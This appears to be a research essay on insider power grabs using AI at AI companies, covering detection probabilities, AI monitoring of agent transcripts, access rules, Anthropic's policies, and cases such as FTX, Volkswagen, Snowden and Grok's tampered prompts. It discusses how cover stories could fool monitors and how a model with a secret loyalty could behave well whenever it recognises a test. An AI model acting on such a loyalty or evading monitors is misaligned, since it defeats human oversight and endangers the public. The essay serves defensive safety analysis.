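| Accomplices | Seizing power | Observers, staff whose work he still needs, and people who refuse to work for him afterwards |
| The company's ordinary staff | Running the company with few people watching | Accomplices who refuse or talk, and people who refuse to work for him afterwards |
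| Workers and officials in the wider society | Staying in power | Accomplices who refuse or talk, observers, and staff whose work he still needs |

If AI can replace accomplices long before it can replace a country's workers, a leader might repeat Kapp's experience, taking power easily and losing it within days. A leader who understood this might not try, but Lüttwitz and Kapp went ahead with almost no preparation for governing, and someone who believed a rival was about to seize power might take the same risk.

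Losing the ordinary staff first is worrying for a different reason, as it leaves fewer people who might report a plot. Suppose that in the 15-person company, everyone outside the plot has an independent 5 per cent chance of noticing and reporting it. If AI replaces the accomplices first, the leader can act alone, but there is a 51 per cent chance that at least one of the 14 other employees reports him. If AI replaces the ten researchers first, he needs two accomplices, but only one lead and one administrator remain outside the plot, and the chance that at least one of them reports him is 10 per cent. An accomplice might also betray him, or someone he approached might refuse and talk. Even so, he could easily be safer than if he acted alone among 14 employees.

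If AI can replace a country's workers and officials before it can replace a plotter's accomplices, those already in power benefit most. A head of state who gradually dismantles the checks on his authority does not need to seize power suddenly, and automation would weaken the strikes and resignations that might otherwise stop him.

A plotter could wait until AI can replace all of these people. But waiting has risks: others may catch up with his technology, governments may pass new rules, and someone may find evidence of what he has already done.

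### How AI monitoring could expose a plot

Automation could also make a plot more likely to be exposed, because AI can read far more transcripts than people can. Pistillo and colleagues calculate from Anthropic's figures that agents on its most-used internal platform produce roughly 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. If a plot left traces in 1,000 of a week's transcripts and staff read 50 at random, the chance that they would read one with traces would be at most 0.1 per cent.

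Monitors can make detection much more likely. If the 100,000 or so transcripts that they flag each week included all 1,000 from the plot, 50 random picks from the flags would have a 39 per cent chance of finding at least one. At Anthropic, other AI systems filter and summarise the flags before people see them, so the picks are not random and serious cases should rise to the top. But if the plotter's cover story fooled the monitors into flagging only ten of the 1,000, 50 random picks would have only a 0.5 per cent chance of finding at least one.

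Monitors can also be fast. In a recent incident at OpenAI, the monitoring system flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. Stopping the run took another two and a half hours, still far less than the years it took to expose the secrets Grimes studied.

However, a story that convinces one copy of a monitor will probably convince the others, so adding copies does not raise the chance of a report the way adding people might. Monitors may also share blind spots with the agents they watch, or collude with them. Anthropic acknowledges that there are "simple ways to disable monitoring".

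The more basic problem is that companies built these systems to catch agents that disobey people, but in an insider power grab the agent would be doing what a person had asked. To catch that, a monitor would have to treat the chief executive's instruction as possible misconduct and report it to someone he could not overrule or dismiss.

Pistillo and colleagues propose that companies test their own oversight by planting deliberate flaws, such as code changes with hidden backdoors, and counting how many get past both the monitors and the staff. They point out that no company has yet published such a test of its human reviewers. A company could also plant a fake order, in the chief executive's name, to make the next model secretly loyal to him.

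## Cases in which a few insiders misused what many people ran

Until companies publish tests like these, real cases of insider misuse are the best evidence of what colleagues notice and do about it. In each of the four cases below, one or more insiders misused something that many other people kept running. None of the cases was an attempt to seize a state. Court records, official reports or the organisation's own statements give some idea of who knew.

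### FTX

FTX was an exchange where customers deposited money and traded cryptocurrency. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, also controlled the trading firm Alameda Research. While most of FTX's staff ran a working exchange, Alameda used customers' deposits for investments, property, political donations and loan repayments.

*Report of Robert J. Cleary, Examiner* (Cleary, 2024) explains how Alameda got the money. FTX directed customers to pay into bank accounts that Alameda controlled. Its software also gave Alameda special permission to run a negative balance, a $65 billion line of credit, and an exemption from the feature that automatically closed customers' losing positions. A court put the customers' losses at about $8 billion and sentenced Bankman-Fried to 25 years in prison. Three other executives pleaded guilty: Alameda's head, Caroline Ellison; FTX's chief technical officer, Gary Wang;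 and its head of engineering, Nishad Singh.

Cleary, whom the bankruptcy court appointed to review the investigations, understood that only a small group of executives had taken part in the core fraud. He relied partly on Sullivan & Cromwell, a law firm that had advised FTX before its collapse, but also on evidence from the trial. FTX's new chief executive, John Ray, also told the court that "a very small group" had held control (Fortune, 2022). The group's exact share of the workforce is unknown because FTX had no complete list of its employees when it went bankrupt, and some had resigned orally or by text message.

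Two of FTX's senior lawyers saw part of the scheme without understanding it. Ryne Miller, general counsel of its American exchange, learned in the summer of 2022 that Alameda was exempt from automatic liquidation, but investigators found no evidence that he knew of the fraud. Can Sun, general counsel of the main exchange, learned of the exemption in August or September. He testified that he did not know it let Alameda withdraw customers' money until Singh told him on 7 November, four days before the bankruptcy. In August 2022, an FTX subsidiary had assured an American regulator that Alameda had no special access to the exchange. The outside lawyers who advised on this statement relied on what FTX told them.

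Other employees understood enough to complain. Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that investigated for the bankrupt company, found settlements worth more than $25 million with seven people who had alleged wrongdoing. One was a lawyer at Alameda who raised concerns about its handling of customers' funds. Alameda's general counsel, Daniel Friedberg, dismissed the lawyer, who had been in the job for less than three months and then received a $2 million settlement. Another alleged that FTX was mixing customers' money with its own.

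An executive at the American exchange wrote to Bankman-Fried, Singh and Friedberg that FTX was misleading regulators and investors. Friedberg suggested that the executive apologize to Bankman-Fried. The executive resigned and settled for more than $16 million. After settling with another complainant, FTX hired that person's law firm for more than $200,000 a month. By the time FTX went bankrupt, the firm had produced one three-page memorandum.

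Quinn Emanuel concluded that FTX's lawyers had paid to settle such complaints without properly investigating them. The bankrupt company also sued Friedberg, alleging that he had helped divert money to executives. That case was still pending when Cleary reported. More than four people may therefore have knowingly helped.

The misuse began when the exchange opened in 2019 and continued until November 2022, despite seven complaints in three years. People still considered FTX financially sound as late as 20 October, when a court approved its purchase of another company's assets. On 2 November, the news site CoinDesk revealed that Alameda held a great deal of FTT, a token that FTX had created. Four days later, the founder of the rival exchange Binance announced that his company would sell its own FTT. The token's price collapsed, and customers rushed to withdraw money that FTX did not have.

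### Volkswagen's emissions software

Many more people knew about the cheating at Volkswagen. The company admitted, in a statement of facts agreed with the U.S. Department of Justice, that six supervisors, along with other employees, had deceived American regulators and customers between May 2006 and November 2015.

Three of these supervisors had realised that Volkswagen could not design a diesel engine that would meet strict new limits on nitrogen oxides and still attract enough buyers. Engineers under them wrote software that recognised the official emissions test, in which a car runs on rollers through a published sequence of speeds. The car kept its emissions within the limit during the test, but on the road they were sometimes 35 times as high.

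The engineers knew what the software was for. In May 2006, one warned colleagues by email that a version borrowed from Audi was only for beating the test and absolutely could not be used. That autumn, engineers took their objections to the head of engine development, who decided to go ahead and told them, in effect, not to get caught.

Some of the cars began to break down in 2012, and engineers suspected that the software was to blame. They explained the software to two more supervisors using a document, which both supervisors told them to destroy. One of the two, who would soon oversee about 10,000 employees, later authorised a change that helped the software recognise tests by checking whether anyone was turning the steering wheel.

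Volkswagen also had help from IAV, an engineering firm it half owned. According to the firm's plea agreement with the U.S. Department of Justice, an IAV manager knew the software's purpose by 2008 and told employees to keep working on it.

The exact number of people who knew about the cheating is unclear. About 40 employees of Volkswagen and Audi deleted documents in 2015 as the company prepared to confess, but some of them may have learned of it only then. Even if all 40 had known for years, they would have been a tiny fraction of a workforce of hundreds of thousands. Most of the others built, sold and serviced cars. Mechanics who installed the improved software during routine maintenance probably believed, as customers did, that it was an ordinary update. About 585,000 cars sold in the United States contained cheating software.

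Regulators discovered the cheating because researchers at West Virginia University measured emissions on real roads. Two of the three cars they tested emitted up to about 40 times the limit. Volkswagen learned of the results in March 2014 and spent more than a year giving regulators false explanations. The regulators ran their own tests, asked increasingly specific questions and finally threatened not to approve the 2016 models. In August 2015, an employee disobeyed his superiors and told California's regulator that the cars treated their emissions differently during tests.

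The employee's disclosure came nearly nine years after people inside the company first objected. The people he told already suspected the truth, had measurements to check his account against, and could stop Volkswagen from selling its cars.

### Edward Snowden

Snowden saw what he considered wrongdoing and exposed the PRISM surveillance programme by using his access in ways his employer had forbidden. He was not trying to take power, but his case illustrates how much one person in a technical role can get access to.

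The National Security Agency had about 30,000 staff, by the figure Grimes used. Snowden worked for it in Hawaii as a contract systems administrator. He took an estimated 1.5 million classified documents, according to the House Intelligence Committee (2016). He began mass downloading on 12 July 2012, according to the official highlights of the committee's report. In May 2013 he told his supervisor that he needed treatment for epilepsy and then left for Hong Kong, according to the committee's review. The public learned of the leak in June, when journalists began publishing the documents he had given them.

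The NSA (2014) told Congress in a memo that a civilian employee had let Snowden use his credentials without knowing that Snowden planned to disclose anything. The employee lost his security clearance and later resigned. The Los Angeles Times' *Three former NSA workers accused of aiding Snowden* (2014) reports that the agency also barred a member of the military and another contractor from its systems, though the memo did not describe what they had done. On this evidence, Snowden may have been the only person who knew the plan.

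The Intercept (2016) disputes the accuracy of the committee's report, which is very hostile to Snowden. The committee did not interview him, and it relied on officials who had read reports of interviews with his co-workers. But much of the dispute is about his honesty and motives, which matter less here than his access.

Snowden needed only to copy documents and carry them away, whereas someone who took an AI model's weights would still need chips to run them.

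### Grok's instructions

Elon Musk's company xAI makes Grok, a chatbot that answers questions on the social network X. A system prompt is the standing instructions a company gives its chatbot. Changing it requires no new training and can alter the answers that a huge number of people receive.

In February 2025, users noticed that Grok's system prompt contained an instruction to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results* (Nolan, 2025) reports that, according to xAI co-founder Igor Babuschkin, an employee made the change without asking anyone because they thought it would help. xAI's code reviewers missed it, according to his account in eWeek. Users could find the instruction because xAI let them read the prompt, and the company removed it after users complained.

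On 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when people asked it about unrelated subjects. It continued for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*. Grok's developer, xAI, blamed an "unauthorised modification" by an employee, The Star's *Elon Musk's AI company says Grok chatbot focus on South Africa's racial* (2025) reported. The company said the change had bypassed its review process, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), and promised new checks and round-the-clock monitoring. It also began publishing Grok's prompts on GitHub, a code-sharing site, so that the public could review every change, IT-Online reports.

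Almost everything known about who made these changes comes from xAI. Babuschkin said Musk had no part in the February change, but outsiders cannot check whether either employee acted alone. xAI didn't say what happened to the people responsible for the May change, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

After Grok posted antisemitic remarks in July 2025, lawmakers asked xAI which of the promised checks it had introduced (U.S. Senate, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism*, 2025). The software developer Simon Willison found that an instruction xAI blamed for the remarks did not appear in the history of its published prompts. Publishing a prompt helps outsiders catch misuse only if the chatbot is using that prompt.

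### Why colleagues did not stop them

| Case | People who ran the system | People who knowingly took part | How long it lasted | Who exposed it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FTX | The exchange's staff, of whom it had no complete list | At least four executives | About 3½ years | A news site and a rival exchange |
| Volkswagen | Hundreds of thousands of employees | Six supervisors and other staff, perhaps dozens in all | 9½ years | University researchers and regulators, then an employee |
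| Snowden | About 30,000 NSA staff | Probably one contractor | 10 months | Snowden himself |
| Grok | xAI's staff, far fewer than the NSA's | One employee each time, by xAI's account | Briefly in February, several hours in May | Users |

In the Snowden and Grok cases, one person already had enough access to act without an accomplice who might have refused. Snowden's colleague and xAI's reviewers each had a chance to stop the misuse, but the colleague did not know why Snowden wanted the credentials, and the reviewers missed the February change. A rule requiring a second person's approval would not have helped much if that person had approved whatever a trusted colleague asked for.

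At FTX, a few executives were enough to misuse the company, and the lawyers who knew about Alameda's exemption did not realise what it allowed. Other people did recognise a problem, but their complaints failed because they went to Friedberg and other insiders, who had good reasons to suppress them. Volkswagen's engineers also understood the cheating, and they reported it to managers who then approved it.

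Volkswagen's secret lasted longest even though the most people knew it. Suppose 20 employees knew for nine years and each had an independent 1 per cent chance per year of telling an outsider. The chance that all of them would stay silent is 0.99<sup>180</sup>, or about 16 per cent. If each had a 0.1 per cent chance per year, it would be about 84 per cent. The engineers may have been unusually discreet, but they also did not decide independently. They had all seen their superiors hear the objections and carry on, which would discourage most people from objecting again.

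Detection seems to have depended more on how easily outsiders could see the effects than on how many people were involved. Anyone who asked Grok about baseball and got an answer about South Africa could tell something was wrong. Discovering Volkswagen's cheating required measuring equipment on a moving car. FTX's customers could not see that their money was missing until many of them asked for it at once.

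A secret loyalty in an AI model would be most like Volkswagen's emissions software, because the model would behave well whenever it recognised a test. Volkswagen's software passed official tests for years, and researchers discovered the cheating by measuring emissions in conditions the software was not built to recognise. Testers could try the same with an AI model, but a capable model might recognise far more kinds of test than a car can.

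All four cases became public, but the misuse at FTX, Volkswagen and the NSA stayed secret long enough for someone who needed only six months.

### The plots missing from the record

These cases are famous because the misuse went ahead and somebody later exposed it. Plots that failed when the first potential accomplice refused are mostly missing from the record, and so are plots that nobody has discovered. Missing the failed plots makes misuse look easier than it is, while missing the undiscovered ones makes it look harder.

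Suppose 100 executives each ask a colleague to help with a fraud, 90 colleagues refuse, and those 90 executives give up without anyone reporting them. If investigators later uncover all ten frauds that went ahead, every known case will involve a colleague who agreed. Staff will look easy to corrupt, although nine in ten refused. Refusals by potential accomplices may therefore prevent more fraud than the known cases suggest.

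Grimes's data omit undiscovered plots, as Hagen noted, which makes secrecy look harder to keep than it is. The omission may also make the typical plot look larger than it is. Suppose there are 100 plots involving three people each and 100 involving 40, and investigators discover 10 per cent of the small ones and half of the large ones. The record will contain ten small plots and 50 large ones, so large plots will appear five times as common as small ones when the two are equally common.

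FTX is a reason to take undiscovered plots seriously. It collapsed after a competitor decided to sell a token, and it might have lasted much longer if prices had risen instead. Some companies with similar secrets may have had better luck and never been caught.

These four cases are too few to estimate how often insiders succeed, and they are not a random sample even of known cases. They do show that a few people can misuse a large organisation for years, and that employees can understand a scheme and object to it without stopping it.

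### How far fraud and leaks resemble seizing a state

The early stages of a covert seizure could look much like these cases. A plotter would need access that others do not have, a respectable explanation for it, and colleagues who either believe the explanation or complain to the wrong person. Alameda's privileges are a particularly close parallel to a secret loyalty, because FTX's staff maintained software that favoured one party, and most of them did not know that it did.

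Later stages would be very different, because a fraud can work for as long as nobody notices it, whereas someone seizing a state must eventually give orders in public and get people to obey them. He would also face soldiers, police and intelligence agencies that can use force against him. The insiders in these cases could not resist such force. Bahamian authorities arrested Bankman-Fried a month after FTX went bankrupt, as Fortune (2023) reports. Volkswagen agreed to pay $4.3 billion in penalties, according to the U.S. Department of Justice, and American prosecutors charged six of its executives and employees. Snowden avoided arrest only by staying in Russia.

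States also watch for threats to themselves more actively than regulators watched FTX or Volkswagen. American regulators certified Volkswagen's cars based largely on the company's own statements and a test whose details it knew in advance. An army would probably check an AI system more carefully before using it in weapons, though it might still miss a well-hidden loyalty to someone else.

An engineer who goes along with false emissions figures can tell himself that the harm is small and that other carmakers probably cheat as well. Helping to overthrow a government would be much harder to excuse, so more of the employees who understood the plan would probably refuse or report it.

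Accomplices would also find it harder to change sides afterwards. Bankman-Fried's accomplices could testify against him in return for leniency only because he did not control the courts.

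## Access rules and how many people they require

Snowden and the xAI employees could act alone because their employers had given them enough access to do so. An AI company therefore partly determines how many accomplices a plotter would need when it decides who can reach its model weights, change a training run or approve a release.

### What different rules do

Individual access gives each person their own account, with only the permissions their job requires. The company can then tell who did what, and fewer people can do anything dangerous. A plotter who needs someone to copy a model's weights still has to win over or deceive only one person, but he has far fewer people to choose from if five engineers have that access instead of 200.

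Two-party authorisation can increase the number of people a plotter needs, as long as the second person understands the request well enough to refuse it. Separation of duties, which Davidson recommended for building and testing a model, splits a whole process between people, so the plotter needs an accomplice at every stage where an honest person would notice something wrong.

Logging adds observers, because people who were not there can read the record later, provided the plotter cannot alter it first. The seizure group stays the same size, because logging does not stop anyone.

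In an independent review, someone whose job does not depend on the leader examines the work. A plotter has to recruit or deceive the reviewer if the work cannot continue without the reviewer's approval, but a reviewer who can only comment is another observer.

### Two approvals in the 15-person company

In the invented company of 15 people, the leader needed help from one of two post-training leads and one of two administrators. Suppose the company now requires both administrators to approve sensitive access. The seizure group grows from three people to four, and either administrator can stop the plot by refusing.

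| | Either administrator can approve | Both must approve |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the seizure group | 3 | 4 |
| Administrators who must refuse to stop the plot | 2 | 1 |
| Chance that three random employees stop the plot by refusing to work | 7% | 42% |
| Chance that the same three stop the company | 40% | 75% |
| Leader's chance of finding his accomplices, if each person has a 10% chance of agreeing | 4% | 0.2% |

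The rule can let an administrator block legitimate work as well as a plot. The 75 per cent figure applies only if ordinary operations need both approvals too. One administrator could then stop the company by falling ill, resigning or withholding approval to get a pay rise. If the rule covers only rare and dangerous actions, the figure stays at 40 per cent, so the company's choice of which actions to cover matters a great deal.

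The rule also works less well if the leader has chosen his senior staff for their loyalty. If each has a 50 per cent chance of agreeing, the rule lowers his chance of finding all the accomplices he needs from 56 to 19 per cent, which is still high.

Careless approval further weakens a rule that requires two administrators to approve a request. Suppose each administrator has a 10 per cent chance of joining the plot, and an honest one approves half of all requests without checking them. The leader's chance of getting past both is then about 30 per cent, compared with 1 per cent if they always checked. It is also higher than the 19 per cent chance he would have if he needed approval from only one of them but both always checked.

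Approvals can easily become a formality. In February 2026, Anthropic described how its staff reviewed commands proposed by AI coding agents. The review seemed weak even against simple attempts to make a command look relevant, probably because almost none of the commands were malicious and people had stopped being cautious. Most users had also set the system to approve code changes automatically. These staff were reviewing an AI's commands rather than a colleague's requests, but an administrator who sees hundreds of honest requests for every suspicious one may also stop being cautious.

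### How many approvals to require

A company is less likely to be held up by absences if it has more administrators than the number of approvals it requires. In the table, each administrator is assumed to be unavailable 10 per cent of the time and, separately, to have a 10 per cent chance of joining a plot.

| Approvals required | Size of the seizure group | Administrators needed to block | Chance that enough are available | Chance that enough would join the plot |
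|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 2 | 3 | 2 | 99% | 19% |
| 2 of 2 | 4 | 1 | 81% | 1% |
| 2 of 3 | 4 | 2 | 97% | 2.8% |
| 3 of 5 | 5 | 3 | 99% | 0.9% |

Requiring three of five administrators is about as convenient as requiring one of two, and slightly safer than requiring both of two. But the company has to employ three more administrators, and five people have access they might misuse in some way the rule does not cover.

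The larger group loses its advantage if the leader has filled it with his supporters, so who appoints the administrators can matter more than how many of them must agree. If each administrator has a 50 per cent chance of joining him, the chance that both members of a group of two join is 25 per cent, but the chance that at least three members of a group of five join is 50 per cent.

### What Anthropic has published

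Anthropic introduced its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections when it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes two-party authorisation for access to model weights. An employee who needs access must identify themselves with a physical security key, give a reason, and get a second person's approval at the time of the request. The permission expires automatically. Some changes to sensitive code also need more reviewers. The company acknowledged that it was still reducing the number of exceptions to its controls.

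These measures mainly make it harder to steal the weights, which a leader might not need to do. He could build in a secret loyalty by changing the model's training, or use the model privately by running it where it already is. A rule about copying weights adds nobody to the seizure group for either plan, though similar rules for training and internal use could.

The ASL-3 standard excluded "sophisticated" insiders from its scope. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) defines a basic insider as one without access to systems that process model weights. A sophisticated insider has lasting access to those systems or can request temporary access. The terms refer to access rather than skill, so a skilled hacker on the sales team would count as a basic insider.

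Anthropic had recently widened this exclusion, in what it called a minor revision. The change log for its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that, until 14 May 2025, the company had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders". When it announced the ASL-3 protections later that month, Anthropic said it would continue to improve defences against more sophisticated insiders.

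In February 2026, Anthropic still considered sophisticated insiders out of scope, writing that defending against them would take more investment in security than it had yet achieved. Even so, such insiders needed a second employee's approval to access model weights, and users of the most powerful accounts had to log in again every hour. But Anthropic did not claim that these controls would be enough.

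Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, makes more ambitious recommendations for the industry as a whole. Once AI can replace all of the company's researchers at a competitive cost, or automated research has dramatically accelerated progress, developers should make a strong case that even malicious insiders with the highest level of access would gain little ability to cause a catastrophe. This would probably require an internal usage policy and controls that stop anyone, "up to and including the company's CEO", from getting around it.

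Anthropic says it cannot commit to these recommendations unconditionally on its own, because a careful company that paused to meet them could fall behind careless ones. That is a reasonable concern about pausing research, but a weaker reason not to limit what a chief executive can do alone, since most research does not depend on the chief executive having special access. The question may also be urgent. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) says it is plausible that AI could fully automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027.

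Anthropic's plans rely more on monitoring. By 1 January 2027, it aims to have central records of all its critical AI development and to use AI systems to search them for security threats and worrying behaviour by human and AI insiders. If the records cover post-training thoroughly, someone building a secret loyalty into a model would leave evidence in them.

Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) reports that the company has also built a prototype that checks whether a model's answers come from a particular set of weights. This could expose someone who secretly replaced an approved model with an altered one, but not a loyalty already in the model when the company approved it.

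Anthropic has stopped routinely running one check that might have exposed such a loyalty, in which it reviewed a representative sample of post-training data and rewards for serious conflicts with Claude's constitution. In October 2026 it reported that the check had found nothing its other reviews were missing. That is a sensible reason to drop a check for honest mistakes, but a check for deliberate tampering should almost always find nothing. Part of its value is in deterring people who expect it to be run.

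### The dispute over cloud providers' staff

Claude runs in data centres owned by Amazon, Google and Microsoft, so some people outside Anthropic work near machines that hold Claude's weights. In late 2025, critics of Anthropic and some of its employees argued publicly over whether those people counted as insiders.

In its 2025 policy, Anthropic promised strong protection against "corporate espionage teams" but not against sophisticated insiders. The critics took "insiders" to mean Anthropic's own employees. On that reading, Anthropic had promised to stop one of its cloud providers from stealing its model weights, and the critics doubted that it could if a senior executive at the provider supported the theft.

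An Anthropic employee replied that an insider is anyone with authorised access, whoever employs them, which is also how some security authorities use the word. He added that the policy was not about this kind of theft, and that executives were unlikely to support one. Another employee, who worked on security, said Anthropic applied the ASL-3 protections in cloud environments without exceptions. A defender of the cloud providers pointed out that working in a data centre does not give someone access to customers' data, because providers design their systems to prevent it.

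The wording of the policy favours the critics, because Anthropic attached its footnote about insiders to the phrase "internal employees". The footnote's definition is also confusing, because it refers to access to systems that process weights, while the Anthropic employee said he had been thinking of authorised access to the weights themselves. One critic estimated that the broader reading could exclude 2,000 to 3,000 people from the policy's promise, whereas he had expected 50 to 100. The employee did not believe that thousands of people at the providers had authorised access. Both sides thought a theft of this kind was unlikely at the time.

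An access rule increases the number of accomplices a plotter needs only if it covers every route to the same result. Suppose the 15-person company requires both administrators to approve access, but a technician at its cloud provider could grant the same access alone. The leader then needs only the technician and one post-training lead, so the seizure group is back to three and neither administrator can block the plot.

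Cloud providers could also make a plot harder. If sensitive access needed approval from someone at the provider as well as someone at the AI company, the company's leader would have to recruit or deceive someone he could not fire. Anthropic requires its partners to have equivalent controls, including logs, approval for access and protection against their own insiders. They are mainly meant to protect Anthropic from its partners, but similar controls could protect the public from a company's leader.

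### Whether rules bind the chief executive

An access policy may not increase the number of accomplices a leader needs if the leader can overrule it. Davidson and colleagues recommend security that is robust even against executives, who could demand exclusive access to the best systems.

A leader might try to get around a two-administrator rule by replacing administrators who refuse. If each candidate has a 10 per cent chance of agreeing, he would have to ask 20 people on average to find two accomplices, and the 18 who refused would know about the plan. It would be safer to change the rule so that he no longer needed the administrators' approval, because he could give a respectable reason for the change without telling anyone about the plan.

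Companies do change their rules. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed it to pausing if it could not put adequate protections in place in time. In February 2026 the company replaced that policy with a version that separates its own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, writing in a personal capacity in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, points out that the company could always revise its policy and had warned that it might do so if competitors did not make similar commitments.

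This shows that a company may not keep a voluntary rule when it becomes hard to follow, though none of it suggests that anyone at Anthropic was trying to gain power. Mowshowitz expects the leading companies to change or ignore a threshold if a model crosses it in a way that seems harmless, although he thinks their decisions about releasing models have been good so far.

A published rule still has some value, because people can see when it changes. Critics were able to argue about the insider exclusion because Anthropic had recorded the revision. But a chief executive could get an exemption without any change to the policy. In February 2026, Anthropic's monitoring of its coding agents left out a fairly small minority of employees who had opted out, for example because they worked with private user data. Anthropic says it has since extended the monitoring and is building controls to prevent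 employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections. A leader who wanted an exemption would seek it deliberately, so it matters more who can grant one and who finds out.

#### Boards

A board of directors could keep that power for itself. At Anthropic, changes to the safety policy are proposed by the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying it out. The board approves the changes after consulting the independent trust that can elect most of the directors. This would make it harder for a chief executive to weaken the policy alone, but directors who believed his explanation for a change would unwittingly help him.

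The board also has to learn that something is wrong. Anthropic lets staff report breaches of its policy anonymously, gives them more than one person to report to, and updates the board every quarter. If a report is about the Responsible Scaling Officer, at least one recipient must be a director. The policy has no such rule for reports about the chief executive, the person most able to lead an insider power grab. A quarterly update might also come too late if he were close to acting.

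At least 200 employees receive the company's complete risk reports. This gives them another way to notice problems, because they can compare what the company says about its controls with what they see at work.

#### Logs that leaders cannot alter

Access records are most useful against a chief executive if neither he nor anyone who reports to him can change them. The company could immediately send a copy of each new record to its board or an outside organisation. A plotter would then have to recruit someone there, avoid doing anything that looked unusual, or finish before anyone read the records.

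Anthropic's planned central records could provide this kind of protection, but their value will depend on who controls them. If the alerts go to the chief executive's subordinates, he may be able to explain them away. Using AI to search the records also doesn't increase the number of people needed for a seizure if the leader can retrain the AI or tell it what to ignore.

#### Rules that outsiders enforce

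Davidson and colleagues concede that a powerful leader could remove many safeguards on the way to seizing power, but they give three reasons to build them anyway. A leader cannot remove some safeguards alone, such as government oversight or terms of service that the technology itself enforces. Others will be harder to remove if they cause little inconvenience and staff understand why they exist. And a leader might think seriously about seizing power only if he sees a clear opportunity, which safeguards could prevent.

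The last reason is stronger than it may look, since they think most plausible plotters start out wanting something more moderate. A chief executive who has not yet thought of seizing power has little reason to resist limits on his own access, and might welcome them as protection against a successor or a rival. The same limits would be much harder to introduce after he had started planning.

### Outsiders with access to the companies

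Outside evaluators are harder for a leader to control than his own staff. On 15 October 2026, Anthropic announced that it had given six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, access similar to that of its own employees. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) compares them to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and fewer rights to publish.

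OpenAI followed in November with a broader but more limited arrangement. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names four organisations: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay that might be harmless for research on how models behave could be disastrous for a report about a nearly complete plot.

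As far as the announcements show, neither company needs these evaluators' approval to train, use or release a model, so they do not add to the seizure group. They could still make a plot much riskier by reporting it. In an earlier example, a leader restricted access until only 20 employees could notice anything, each with a 1 per cent chance of reporting him, which left an 18 per cent chance of at least one report. Adding six outsiders, each with a 20 per cent chance of noticing and reporting, would raise that to 79 per cent.

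That 20 per cent is optimistic unless the evaluators look for misconduct by people, and METR's published work is mainly about AI systems. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticised Anthropic's February risk report for overlooking that AI could greatly speed up research before fully automating it. The review shows that an outsider can publicly disagree with the company, but an evaluator studying how much AI speeds up research may never see a list of who has exemptions from monitoring.

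Under Anthropic's rules, outside reviewers of its risk reports cannot have a financial interest in the company or close personal relationships with its staff, and the independent trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to request a review. It had not requested one for the August report, as Mowshowitz noted, so this power had not yet added any observers.

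Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire external auditors by 31 December 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due a month later, so the companies will have to choose auditors before they know exactly what the auditors should check.

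The internal teams will probably report to the executives they might need to investigate. An external auditor can be more independent, but a company that chooses and pays its auditor can also replace one who causes trouble. The new standards could reduce this risk by requiring a company to tell its board and the government whenever it dismisses an auditor. They could also require auditors to check whether anyone, including the chief executive, can use the most capable models without either a second person's approval or a record that someone else will read.

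## Whether the argument from staff leverage confuses the two

Auditors and access rules would be less urgent if a leader's dependence on his staff already made a power grab hopeless. The staff-leverage argument is that it does. In steps, the reasoning is:

1. A leader can use the company's AI to seize power only while the company keeps running.
2. The company keeps running only while its staff keep working, and the leader could not replace the most important of them in time.
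3. If those staff learned that he was trying to seize power, they would stop working for him.
4. An attempt to seize power would therefore stop the company and defeat itself.
5. A leader who can foresee this will not try.

Steps 1 to 3 can all be true while step 4 is false, because step 4 also requires that staff will know of the plan. Step 3 covers only what they would do if they knew. Similarly, an employer would dismiss a bookkeeper he knew was stealing, but a bookkeeper can steal for years and keep the job if the employer never finds out.

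Either of two further premises would fill the gap between step 3 and step 4. The overlap premise is that the plot needs the knowing help of the same people whose departure would stop the company, so the leader has to tell them about it. The discovery premise is that he can leave them out of the plot, but they will find out in time to stop it by leaving. Anyone who goes from step 3 to step 4 without either premise is treating the operating group and the seizure group as the same people.

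### What writers on staff power have claimed

Brookings's examples of the influence of technical staff at AI companies are about everyday decisions, such as which features to build first, how to test a model and whom to hire. They are not about power grabs, although its description of these staff as "society's first line of defense and its last" sounds like a claim about them. Brookings also describes how staff could press for a representative on the board, or for a works council through which employees advise executives.

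Lovely calls AI workers a rare bulwark against authoritarianism, but he is writing about a government that wants AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. He thinks workers can strongly influence whether their employers sign a Pentagon contract, but he does not expect them to turn the companies away from what he sees as their main aim, automating everyone's work. Neither he nor Brookings claims that staff could stop a leader who hid his plans from them.

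Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Davidson for 80,000 Hours, came closer to that claim. He asked whether a plotter might be too nervous to start, because an accomplice could back out and expose him. This concerns betrayal within the group seizing power, and it would apply just as well to a company whose staff were all easy to replace.

Davidson's main reason for optimism is different. He thinks a power grab probably won't happen, because power is still widely distributed and people can see the danger coming. Employees don't want a few colleagues to take complete control of the company, and the rest of society doesn't want one company to take control of it, so both have reason to insist on safeguards now, before there is any plot to discover.

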